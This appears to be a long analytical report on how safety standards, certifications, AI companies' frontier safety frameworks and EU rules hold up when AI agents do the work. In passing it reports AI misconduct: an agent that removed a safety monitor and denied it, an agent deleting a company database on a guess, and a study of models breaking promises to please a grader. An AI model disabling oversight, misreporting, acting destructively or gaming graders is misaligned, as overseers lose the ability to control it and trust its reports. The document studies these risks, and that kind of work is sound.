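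A certificate gives customers information even if it changes nothing inside the company. Suppose half of all plants are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones get certified. A certified plant then has an 80% chance of being careful. If agents make the paperwork easy and those shares rise to 90% and 60%, the chance falls to 60%, although no plant has become less safe. These numbers are invented, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, which gives the certificate part of its value as a signal.

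Finally, a standard lets certifiers withhold the certificate until the company improves its design. They keep this power when agents do the work, but it's harder to use well if the documents grow faster than anyone can read them. Asking for the reasons behind a decision also helps less, because an agent's explanation is weak evidence, as in the PocketOS case.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, argues that the problem is not limited to documents. Regulators hold companies responsible on the assumption that the people in them can foresee and control the risks of their work. With an agent, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customer knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. An audit of the customer alone would therefore miss much of what determines whether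 the work is safe.

Some of the reduction in injuries would probably remain if agents did the work. Machine guards and clear exits protect workers regardless of who schedules the inspections, and an agent won't forget to schedule one. But the criticisms seem to apply to agents more readily than the benefits do. It took four years and several hundred thousand pounds to produce a safety case for the Nimrod that looked complete but that nobody had thought about, and an agent could now write a better-looking one in an afternoon.

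### Proofs that a machine can check

Some outcome evidence doesn't depend on who did the work. In formal verification, someone states mathematically what a program must do and describes the computer it runs on. A proof shows that the program will meet that statement for every permitted input, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

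Until recently, few companies could afford this. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could review that much text, but nobody has to, because a proof checker checks the proofs.

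The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. Such tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. An input of just 16 bytes has 256¹⁶ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 10²² years to finish. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected through years of Google's tests.

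The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they would expose a relevant fault that the compiler had introduced. This means nobody has to rely on the compiler's qualification. For these properties, it makes no difference whether a person or an agent wrote the library, how competent they were or which process they followed.

Claude proved a narrower claim than "this software is safe". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library could meet all these conditions and still return the wrong picture.

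In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same limitation in AI-written proofs generally. They describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 express the company's own code in mathematical form and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the statement and the mathematical model that somebody chose. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the statement and model becomes the hard part. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but notes that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems with that label still have bugs.

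The valve software shows how much depends on the statement. The agent wrote code that keeps using the last reading if the sensor goes silent. Here are three things someone might ask it to prove:

- The software never crashes.
- It closes the valve whenever the latest reading is 90% or more.
- It closes the valve if no reading arrives for two seconds.

The agent's code can satisfy the first two statements and still let the tank overflow. It fails the third, so the checker will reject any attempt to prove that statement. For code that does satisfy it, a proof covers every possible sequence of readings, which is far more than a programmer's training record could show, but someone has to think of the statement first. If the same agent writes both the statements and the code, it may leave out the silent sensor both times.

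Suppose the code passes all three, and a rag in the housing makes the sensor read 40% when the tank is full. The valve stays open, but every proof is still valid because the proofs cover the sensor's readings, not the actual level of the liquid. The assumption that the readings match the level is at least short enough to write next to the proof. A buyer who received it with the certificate could ask who inspects the sensor.

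Much of the work that management standards require can't be checked by mathematical proof. For example, a proof can't show whether managers really listened to the workers they consulted, or whether a list of hazards includes the one that matters. Outcome evidence for that work has to come from trials, inspections and operating records, which take longer to collect than an agent takes to write the procedure.

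## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks make the same assumptions?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write their own safety standards, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework is a published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and whether to develop it further or release it. Like ISO 9001, these frameworks tell an organisation to assess, review, approve and report. The people who write them, however, work alongside AI agents every day, which the people who wrote ISO 9001 did not.

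Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in version 3.4 since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company was revising it by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

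Each framework sets capability thresholds, and someone has to decide when a model has reached one. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times, and doubling the rate would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

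A script could compare a measurement with 81. But Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. Judging whether those conditions are met requires knowing what the threshold is for.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model had maxed out most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Asking them was sensible, because they used the model every day and could notice weaknesses that no test covered. But they worked for a company that would have taken on extra obligations if it had decided that the model crossed the threshold.

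By November it was harder to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the future models it expected. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

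OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and "expert assessments". By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had run more tests and decided that the model met the threshold. Someone in a hurry to release Astra could have called the August results inconclusive.

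### Approving a release and objecting to one

The frameworks name people most clearly in their rules for approval. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development can continue. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google DeepMind gives the decision to an internal governance body. Anyone reading a company's policy could see that letting a model give final approval would breach it.

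But the people who approve a release depend on information that others give them. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The two officials keep their authority even if they no longer know enough to disagree, as does a ship's master whose agents plan the route.

The frameworks rely on employees below senior management to raise objections. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns about how the company applies its framework. These arrangements work only if employees see enough of the work to notice a problem, and they will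 see less of it as agents do more of it.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model it has placed above the automated-research threshold and insiders judge that the redactions would prevent an outside expert from assessing the risk. Insiders therefore largely decide when a review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. METR examined part of the August report before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

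Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers exclude anyone who has a financial interest in the company, or who is related to, in a relationship with or living with someone who works there. These are sensible precautions against human bias, but they don't cover a reviewer who has Claude read and summarise the 186 pages.

About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic says the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a review that found no problems would have the same limits as a process-based certificate.

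### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law on the same subject (OpenAI, 2026).

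The chapter leaves the central judgements to the companies. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and decides which are acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, which only has to be "appropriate", and then it decides whether to proceed. The people who test the model must be qualified, and in most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk. Companies must promote a healthy risk culture and may not retaliate against workers who report concerns to the authorities. An agent can be a skilled evaluator, but it's unclear what a healthy risk culture would mean for a team made up mostly of agents.

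A few duties need much less judgement. For example, the first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Software can track that deadline, but someone has to recognise the incident first. The code also differs from the companies' frameworks in who reads the results, because companies must send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the EU's AI Office. An official with no stake in the release can then question the reasoning.

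### What AI already does in the companies' safety work

Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures cover the company's work in general, but its models also do work that its safety framework requires.

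One such task is finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and in February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders together. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the reward programmes the company ran on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. This is a fairly good task to automate because a jailbreak can be tested by trying it.

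Monitoring is harder to check. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI describes expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A monitor can read far more than any team of people, but Mythos 5's talk of simulations misled Anthropic's monitor in the security tests.

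AI also reviews the conclusions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its chapter on whether the company's models might secretly work against it. Claude may well find mistakes that tired colleagues missed. But its approval is weak evidence of safety, because a model working against the company would have reason to approve, and even an honest one may make the same errors as the models that helped with the analysis.

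Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems "might be responsible for much of the research and analysis" behind a risk assessment. In that case, it recommends very high standards of evidence and careful attention to whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. This is one of the few passages in any safety standard that plainly account for the possibility that the executor is an AI. But the passage appears among recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

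A mistake described in the August report shows that the human parts of the process are fallible too. Over 11 months, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content were off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). The company has since downgraded a verdict in its February report, which had been through the usual drafting, criticism and approval. A simple automatic check that every filter was on would probably have caught the problem much earlier.

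### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

Some AI companies also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024, covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies.

The company chooses which parts of its management system to have certified, lists the safeguards it applies from the standard's annex, and gives reasons for leaving any out. Within that scope, an auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and does what its documents describe. The certificate doesn't cover services outside the scope or show that any particular model is safe. The standard has no thresholds for automated research or weapons, so an auditor would have no reason to ask whether Anthropic was right to place Mythos 5.2 below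 such a threshold.

The boundaries matter because some of the worst scenarios in the frameworks would begin inside the company. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, the danger of sabotage by an AI system is greatest at major AI companies that use their own models extensively. A model used this way could influence how the company trains later models, or tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. A certificate for the products customers buy need not cover this internal work.

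### The White House deadlines

In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the Trump administration. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed dates for carrying it out, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and is to announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

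The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The incidents in Anthropic's security tests fit that description of unexpected access well. But "unexpected" is another open-textured term, and someone must decide what each model is expected to access before a control can detect unexpected access.

Auditors also need standards to audit against, but the companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Because the standards are internal, six companies could end up with six different sets. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines that do exist limits how much of the monitoring or auditing AI may do.

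It can be hard for outsiders to establish even whether a safety team exists. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Is enough human judgement left?

The companies agree that people must stay involved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems shouldn't build their own successors unsupervised (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). People do something similar when a procedure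 is incomplete, by noticing a problem and refusing to go on.

OpenAI puts more weight on having several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed-off environments during research, tests and close monitoring while employees use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release. But layers that rely on similar models may fail together, as when the same agent controls the gas feed and answers the alarm.

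Anthropic also defends leaving so much to judgement. It can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of measures. Hart made the same point about drafters, who can't foresee every case. The company accepts the drawback that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

That flexibility has grown. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That argument may be right, but the change turns a rule about when to stop into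 a judgement about risks, benefits and competitors, made by people whose company is competing. Anthropic publishes every change to the policy, so outsiders can at least track how it changes, which headquarters couldn't do with the Dutch squadron's routines.

Critics mostly accept that people still make the decisions, but object that those people all work for the company. A review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes but calls the new governance section thin. It finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability. On its website, Google DeepMind commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate".

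Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. METR spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic also announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

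But the public cannot check most of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as aviation regulators trust engineers whose work they can't fully examine. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

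## Can the missing judgement be written down or trained into an agent?

If a procedure works only because the person following it uses good judgement, a company that gives the job to an AI agent can try to write that judgement down, or it can use an agent whose developer has trained it to supply the judgement itself. Researchers at IBM Japan and Amazon have tried writing more down, while Anthropic and OpenAI rely increasingly on training.

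### An expense procedure with the gaps filled in

*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short office procedure. An employee who wants to buy something confirms that it costs less than $250, then asks the manager of the purchasing department for approval. The procedure doesn't cover anything over $250. A clerk would have little trouble following this, but an agent needs to know what to do about an item that costs exactly $250, how to find out who the manager is and which software to use to send the request.

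The agent works from a "skill", a file of instructions and sometimes code for a particular job. A model writes the skill from the procedure, and a developer corrects it. If the company later raises the limit to $300 and has the model write the skill again, the new version loses the corrections.

Nakayama and colleagues built a system that keeps them. It compares the skill before and after the developer's changes and sorts the additions into four categories. Three of these go back into the procedure that people read: clarifications (whether exactly $250 counts), exceptions (who approves if the manager is away) and business rules that staff need to know. Technical details, such as the address of the approval software, go into a separate file of "contextual knowledge".

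Managers own the procedure and might change it once a year, while the operations team owns the contextual knowledge and might update it every quarter. Separating the two keeps the procedure fairly short. In an early trial, the expense procedure grew from 21 lines to 72, while the procedure and contextual knowledge together came to about 446 lines.

The paper describes contextual knowledge as partly tacit, but most of what resembles judgement ends up in the procedure, and the separate file contains mainly technical information. The knowledge came from a developer rather than experienced clerks. The developer used a model's list of gaps to supply it for sample procedures taken mostly from a jobs website. The study therefore shows that a company can record the answers to questions somebody has asked, but it doesn't test whether a company can write down everything a good clerk knows.

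One of the paper's examples shows how a mistake can get through this process. The procedure requires approval from the manager of the purchasing department, but the model's skill specifies the employee's "direct approver", who may be someone else, and the developer's corrected version still has that line.

The paper's main result is a rise from 12% to 58% in the share of rewritten skills that a language model judged equivalent to the developer's. The researchers had a model rewrite the skills for eight procedures, three times each, from the improved procedures and the contextual knowledge. The judge accepted 3 of the 24 new skills when it had only plain instructions, 7 when it also had the contextual knowledge, and 14 when it had both that knowledge and a report that labelled details partly by how consistently they appeared across runs. The improvement is therefore in how the judge explained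 differences between files, and no agent processed an expense in these trials.

The maintenance result is more encouraging. When the researchers revised the procedures in three ways, the contextual knowledge they already had covered 79.5% of the new gaps, leaving about one in five for a person to fill. But the system cannot detect outdated knowledge. If another manager takes over purchasing, the agent may keep sending requests to the previous manager.

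### Giving the agent one step at a time

A more complete text helps only if the agent follows it. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded more often with the more detailed procedures that Schabert and Peters wrote, but it also took more shortcuts. The share of its correct answers that came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. With the thresholds written out, the model could sometimes infer the answer without doing the checks.

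Schabert and Peters propose showing the agent only one step of the procedure at a time. A server sends a step, and the agent carries it out and returns a record of what it did before the server sends the next one. They compared this with giving the agent the whole procedure at once, in 15,475 runs with four models and 13 procedures. With one step at a time, the share of runs in which an agent used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%.

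The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained the most. It reached a correct answer while following the procedure in 67.5% of runs, up from 61.0%. It followed the procedure in 95% of runs, up from 76%, but the share of those runs with a correct answer fell from 80% to 71% because they now included hard cases it used to abandon. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. Working in steps also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

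The type of procedure mattered too. Results improved by an average of 39.8 points on a procedure for detecting spoofed traffic, which some models had mostly ignored when given the whole text. They fell by 21.6 points on a video classification procedure with many branches, because an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead.

Schabert and Peters say their method "repairs process errors, not judgement". An agent that gets a bad procedure one step at a time will follow it consistently and get consistently wrong results. In a pilot, the customer-service procedure led agents to mark cases as escalated before they had considered whether the cases were resolved. The step records showed where this happened, and another agent used them to reorder the steps within a minute. But this fix depended on the benchmark's list of correct answers, which a company handling real complaints wouldn't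 have.

The figures for following the procedure also come from a lenient measure, which doesn't count the order in which the agent used the tools or what it did with the results. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with one step at a time.

### Rules for applying rules

Philosophers have a more basic objection to completing the text. Applying a rule takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether it covers the case in front of them. A second rule could guide that decision, but applying the second rule takes judgement too, and so on without end. Immanuel Kant made this argument in 1781, and Hart's point that guidance on a rule also needs interpreting is a version of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in the company's own rules, comparing them to a written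 constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it in.

In practice the regress often stops quickly. "Under $250" can become "no more than $249.99", and a computer can compare two numbers without interpreting anything. Somebody may then ask whether the price includes delivery, or whether two $200 chairs from the same shop count as one purchase, but each question affects fewer claims than the last. If each round of clarification settled four fifths of the doubtful cases, three rounds would reduce 1,000 to 8.

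The drawback is that somebody has to choose limits in advance, and that one judgement then applies to every later claim. The contextual knowledge for the expense procedure came to include thresholds for detecting duplicate claims: 80% similarity in the text and a 5% tolerance in the amount. Claims from two colleagues who took the same train to the same meeting could easily look like duplicates, whereas a clerk would realise that two people had travelled.

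The objection is much stronger when the clarification is as vague as the original. "Check that the sensor is in good condition" might become "check for damage, contamination or obstruction", but the reader still has to decide whether a film of dust is contamination. The objection also matters more when the cases left unsettled are dangerous. A single unusual valve test could flood a yard, while eight unusual expense claims won't cost a company much.

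An agent that reads "obstruction" must also understand the word, and most of that understanding comes from training. Even a very complete procedure therefore depends partly on what the developer has taught the model.

### Teaching a model to use discretion

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The previous version listed separate principles. Anthropic now explains its reasons instead, because it thinks models need to understand them to act well in new situations. In a statement to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson contrasted this with teaching models to "mechanically follow specific rules".

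Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. It prefers clear rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. By that reasoning, much of a safety procedure should stay as rules. But Anthropic also worries that training a model on narrow rules teaches it the wrong lesson. A model trained to recommend professional help even when that doesn't help the person might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it's talking to.

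When it works, Claude is supposed to consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. This includes working carefully even when nobody will check, admitting mistakes and staying within what it has permission to do. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it may not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist correction. It therefore has less authority than the ship's master. It can decline to take part in something dangerous, as a worried engineer might, but it can't overrule the managers who want to go ahead.

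OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Training can teach a model the general norms of a trade but not the habits of a particular site.

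An agent can also use too much discretion. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise the issue and leave the decision to the person. Suppose an agent gets the clinic procedure, which requires two separate insurance checks but doesn't explain why. An overconfident agent might skip the second check as pointless, much as the Tokai workers bypassed the pipes. An agent that behaved as OpenAI intends would presumably do both checks and ask whether the second was necessary.

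The new Spec also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. This rule seems aimed at the kind of mistake Claude made in Anthropic's security tests, though the exception would have weakened it in those tests because the testers had told the models that nothing was real. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects and not direct ones. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

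### Does the training work?

There is some evidence that judgement can be trained into an agent. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, and reports broad improvement over time. It attributes a small part of the difference between older and newer models to judging the older ones by newer policies. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask better-chosen questions about incomplete tasks. The fall in accidental harm on WorkBench is also encouraging, although newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides this kind of training.

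Neither company thinks it has finished. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before it updated the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Three months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database, acting on a guess.

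A harder problem is that a model can behave well for the wrong reason. During much of its training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

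In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

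| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but rarely when it believed only the company's leaders did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. They had also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it identified the right target each time.

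These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tests covered only coding environments. The study therefore doesn't show that the models companies use today behave this way, or that training on values fails to prevent it. But newer models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

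This matters for procedures because forms usually have no box for an unstated requirement. A technician who cares about the tank looks inside the sensor housing whether or not anyone will ask. An agent that had learned mainly to satisfy graders might do excellent work on everything it expected someone to check, and neglect the rest.

### What an auditor could inspect

A completed text suits an auditor well, because the auditor can read the procedure and the contextual knowledge, see who changed each entry and ask a technician what's missing. In the expense example, anyone who compared "the manager of the purchasing department" with "direct approver" would have found the discrepancy in a few minutes. If the agent receives one step at a time, there is also a record of each step. Schabert and Peters argue that people who know the work can judge such a process without expertise in AI. The auditor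 would still have to check some records against the actual equipment, because an agent can call the right tool and ignore the result.

Trained judgement is harder to audit. The constitution and the Model Spec are public, but they describe what the developers want and not what a particular agent will do. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, which makes it easier to turn into tests, while Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude. An auditor could still ask a company some useful questions:

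- Does the published document apply to the model you use? Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.
- Do your own instructions override any of the developer's defaults? The new Model Spec lets users override its principle on controlling side effects, according to Mowshowitz, so a careless line in a company's prompt could weaken it.
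- What does the agent do with your own incomplete procedures? The company could find out with tests like those in AM-Bench, run on a copy of its system.

Good answers to all three wouldn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. That is partly why Højmark and colleagues trained the false beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt. Repeating their experiment requires retraining the model. Researchers can retrain an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, but a factory's auditor usually can't retrain a commercial one and would have to ask the developer for results. The auditor could at least compare the agent's logs from the week of the audit with those from an ordinary week. If the agent checks much more during the audit, that is a bad sign, as it would be with a technician.

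## What have standards put in the human operator's place?

An auditor who visits once a year can't stop an agent that goes wrong between visits. Regulators and standards committees have looked for a more permanent replacement for the operator. Most often they have chosen another person, who watches the AI instead of doing the work. Some have chosen a written safety argument, a captain on shore or a ban.

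### The human overseer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the company that uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". *Article 26* requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That company must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions presents a risk.

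Both articles explicitly require people to do this oversight, so a company that assigned it only to another AI would be in breach. They also cover some of what people do when a procedure is incomplete, such as noticing problems and refusing to continue. Article 26 gives overseers authority, whereas the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had no power to stop it.

But an overseer is further from the work than an operator. Someone watching from the control room while an agent tests the storage tank's valve can cancel the test at any time but may never see the sensor housing.

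The power to stop an agent also has limits. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data with a single command, so a stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it beforehand. Stopping the valve test halfway could leave the inflow valve open, so someone has to work out in advance what a safe state is.

Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A supervisor watching forty agents may be aware of this bias but have no time to check their output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on this requirement, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might include enough time for checking, but somebody has to decide how much time is necessary.

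The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in writing the technical standards as one reason. It also relaxes a more general duty on companies, which no longer have to ensure that their staff understand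 AI well enough and now only have to take measures that support their learning.

The valve-test agent might not be covered even then. According to the new regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience don't count. If the tank's owner buys a general office agent and has it test a safety valve, the duty to provide oversight may depend on how regulators classify the owner's use.

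### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of commands. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a dangerous command and see whether they approve it.

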